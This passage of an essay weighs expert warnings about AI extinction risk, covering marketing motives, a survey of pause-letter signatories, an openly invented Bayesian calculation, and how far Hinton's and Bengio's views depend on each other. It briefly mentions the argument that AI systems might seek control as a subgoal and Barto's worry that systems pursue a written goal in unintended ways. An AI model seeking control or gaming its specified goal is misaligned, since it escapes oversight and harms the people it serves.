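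This is good evidence against a conspiracy of the whole industry. It is weaker evidence about Altman and Amodei, whose companies sell little except AI and may gain more from a reputation for making something formidable. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In September 2024 he published an essay about the future of AI that didn't mention extinction. Lovely attributes such changes to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the companies grew. A commenter replied that Altman's record fits someone who used the fear to win money and support, then dropped it when safety became expensive. We can't tell from Altman's public statements which of them is right.

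Michael I. Jordan, the Berkeley professor who calls superintelligence science fiction, made a newer version of the charge in October 2026. He told Cerf that the companies' calls to slow down were theatre ahead of selling shares to the public. He said a company that missed its targets could tell shareholders it had been busy saving humanity. He also said that researchers who resign in protest, such as Coxon, get attention and keep their stock options. But someone who keeps a stake in a company and then says its product may kill everyone risks the value of that stake. If Jordan is right about the options, Coxon's warning went further against his interests than it would have without them.

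There is some evidence that fear inside the companies is real. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress. People rarely do these things for marketing, but the staff's distress doesn't prove that their chief executives are sincere.

The marketing charge is a good reason to ignore the executives' signatures, but a poor reason to ignore the rest. Many signatories, including professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, had no AI company to promote, and the list is still long without the executives. An essay in Undark objects that academics also benefit, because a technology that could end humanity makes its researchers seem important and may attract donations to their laboratories. Computer scientists do have that interest,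 but it hardly applies to an expert on pandemics.

### What a signature reveals

A signature costs very little and shows only that someone preferred signing to not signing.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the March 2023 pause letter to ask why they had signed. These were mostly the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and others connected with the students' university. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warned about, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause.

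Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both its request and the reasons for it were wrong. One signatory hadn't read the whole letter. They signed mainly to draw the attention of the public, regulators or developers to AI's dangers. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

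These people worried about very different things, including false information, fraud, lost jobs, weapons and users who grow attached to chatbots. A few shared the letter's concern with extinction. Andrew Barto, who later won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, worried about something close to it. He said a system will find some way to maximise the goal its designers wrote down, but they can't know beforehand how, and the goal may not be what they really wanted.

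Struckman and Kupiec heard from only about a quarter of the people they emailed, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The extinction statement is a single sentence about extinction, so it is harder to sign while rejecting most of it. Still, people may also have signed it to draw more attention to AI's dangers in general. A signature on either document is weaker evidence than an argument such as Bengio's numbered steps, which shows what he believes and why.

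Baeza-Yates also said he had seen the letter's potential for public impact "given the main signatories". Famous signatories can attract others in this way, so a thousand signatures may reflect far fewer than a thousand separate judgements.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose a reader initially gives a claim about AI risk a 2% probability. The odds are then 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio.

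Suppose also that every scientist who studies the claim either warns or denies. If the claim is true, a scientist warns with probability 0.6 and denies with probability 0.4. If it is false, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. A warning is therefore twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.6 / 0.3), and a denial is about 0.57 times as likely (0.4 / 0.7).

| What the reader hears | Multiply the odds by | New odds | Probability |
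|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 2 | 2 to 49 | 3.9% |
| Two independent warnings | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 to 49 | 7.5% |
| Two independent warnings and a denial | 2 × 2 × 4/7 = 2.29 | 2.29 to 49 | 4.5% |
| The same, but the second warning mostly follows the first | 2 × 1.2 × 4/7 = 1.37 | 1.37 to 49 | 2.7% |

The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both numbers. For one warning, this is 2 / (2 + 49), or 3.9%.

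In the last row, the second scientist has heard the first and tends to agree. After hearing a warning, the second scientist might warn with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.75 if it is false. The ratio is then 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2, so the second warning raises the reader's estimate only slightly. The denial cancels most of the increase from the first warning, and the estimate ends up less than one percentage point above where it started.

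Hearing only from people who speak up weakens the evidence further. Suppose ten scientists judge the claim independently, with the original probabilities, and newspapers report two who warn and ignore the rest. At least two of the ten will warn 99.8% of the time if the claim is true, but also 85% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.17, which raises the reader's probability from 2% to only 2.3%, instead of 7.5%. With 20 scientists to choose from, newspapers would almost always find two warnings whether or not the claim is true, so the reader's probability would stay at about 2%.

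If the reader learned that the other eight had all denied the claim, the estimate should fall to about 0.09%. But scientists who say nothing in public haven't necessarily denied it. Hinton kept quiet while he was at Google, and other researchers may be doing the same at their companies. Selection can therefore hide warnings as well as exaggerate them, which is one reason to prefer a survey to a collection of interviews.

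### How far the warnings depend on one another

The ratio for Bengio's warning could be near 2 or near 1.2, depending on how he and Hinton reached their views. Hinton's alarm began with his own research. He said in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson in-person* (2024) that he became acutely aware of the threat at the beginning of 2023, while working on low-power analog computers. Around March he talked to other people who were frightened, such as the Toronto researcher Roger Grosse, and they encouraged him to go public.

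In May 2023 Hinton said that an unnamed professor, quite possibly Grosse, had told him he needed to speak out because people would listen to him. This advice influenced his decision to speak more than it influenced his reasons for worrying. It also shows that people who were already concerned saw the value of his prestige. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* wanted people working on alignment to contact Hinton and coordinate their messages, though there is no sign that anyone did.

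Bengio signed the pause letter a month before Hinton's departure became public, so he wasn't simply following the news. But Hinton's argument about digital computers helped to change his mind. By October 2023 the two had released a paper with 22 other experts in which they asked governments and companies to act, and wanted companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. Hinton said in 2024 that he and Bengio had "very similar views about the dangers". Their later warnings therefore count for less than two separate opinions would.

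Both also drew on, or at least repeated, earlier writers. Bengio is open about this. He had read Russell, and he cites two decades of safety research. Hinton's case is less clear. By May 2023 he was warning that AI systems might seek control as a subgoal, an argument Bostrom and others had made years before. He probably knew of it, because The New Yorker had quoted him in a 2015 profile of Bostrom, but he may still have worked it out for himself.

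Hinton and Bengio each had their own evidence about timing, Hinton from analog computing and Bengio from his unfinished work on reasoning, so a ratio closer to 2 for the second warning seems reasonable on that question. They mostly supported an existing argument on whether powerful systems would seek control, so a ratio closer to 1.2 seems fairer there. LeCun had worked with both men and still disagreed with them, which suggests that personal influence has limits.

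### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

The calculation assumes that readers weigh expert opinion together with what they already believe. Some philosophers think that the belief of a recognised, genuine authority should replace a person's other reasons, not just be added to them. Zagzebski (2014) defends this *pre-emption* thesis in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. It applies when a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves.

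A medical example shows why this view is appealing. Suppose a doctor answers 90% of yes-or-no medical questions correctly and her patient answers 60% correctly, with independent errors. When they disagree, she is right six times out of seven. If he sometimes trusts his own judgement over hers, his beliefs will usually become less accurate.

Pre-emption also prevents readers from counting ChatGPT's abilities twice, once directly and once through Bengio's alarm about them.

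The thesis is much harder to apply to AI risk. A reader who replaces their own reasons with Hinton's opinion would put the probability of extinction above 50%, while one who defers to LeCun would put it at almost zero. The reader would first need grounds to think one of them is reliable on this question, and their forecasting records and prizes don't provide enough.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses when people should defer to AI systems, but the objections it reviews were first raised against deferring to human authorities. An authority can overlook a reason that a layperson has. People in a closed community may defer to the wrong authorities and be unable to correct themselves. Someone who gives up their own reasons may be left with a conclusion they can't explain. Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, in which an authority's opinion can carry great weight but is weighed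 with a person's other reasons instead of replacing them.

He thinks people should withhold or reconsider deference when a question is outside the authority's proven expertise, when the authority shows signs of bias or repeated error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have a reason the authority probably didn't consider. At least the first and third conditions apply to the dispute about extinction. Whether the fourth applies depends on the reader. An epidemiologist who doubts that any engineered virus could kill everyone may have a reason that Hinton never considered, and she shouldn't discard it just because he has a Nobel Prize.
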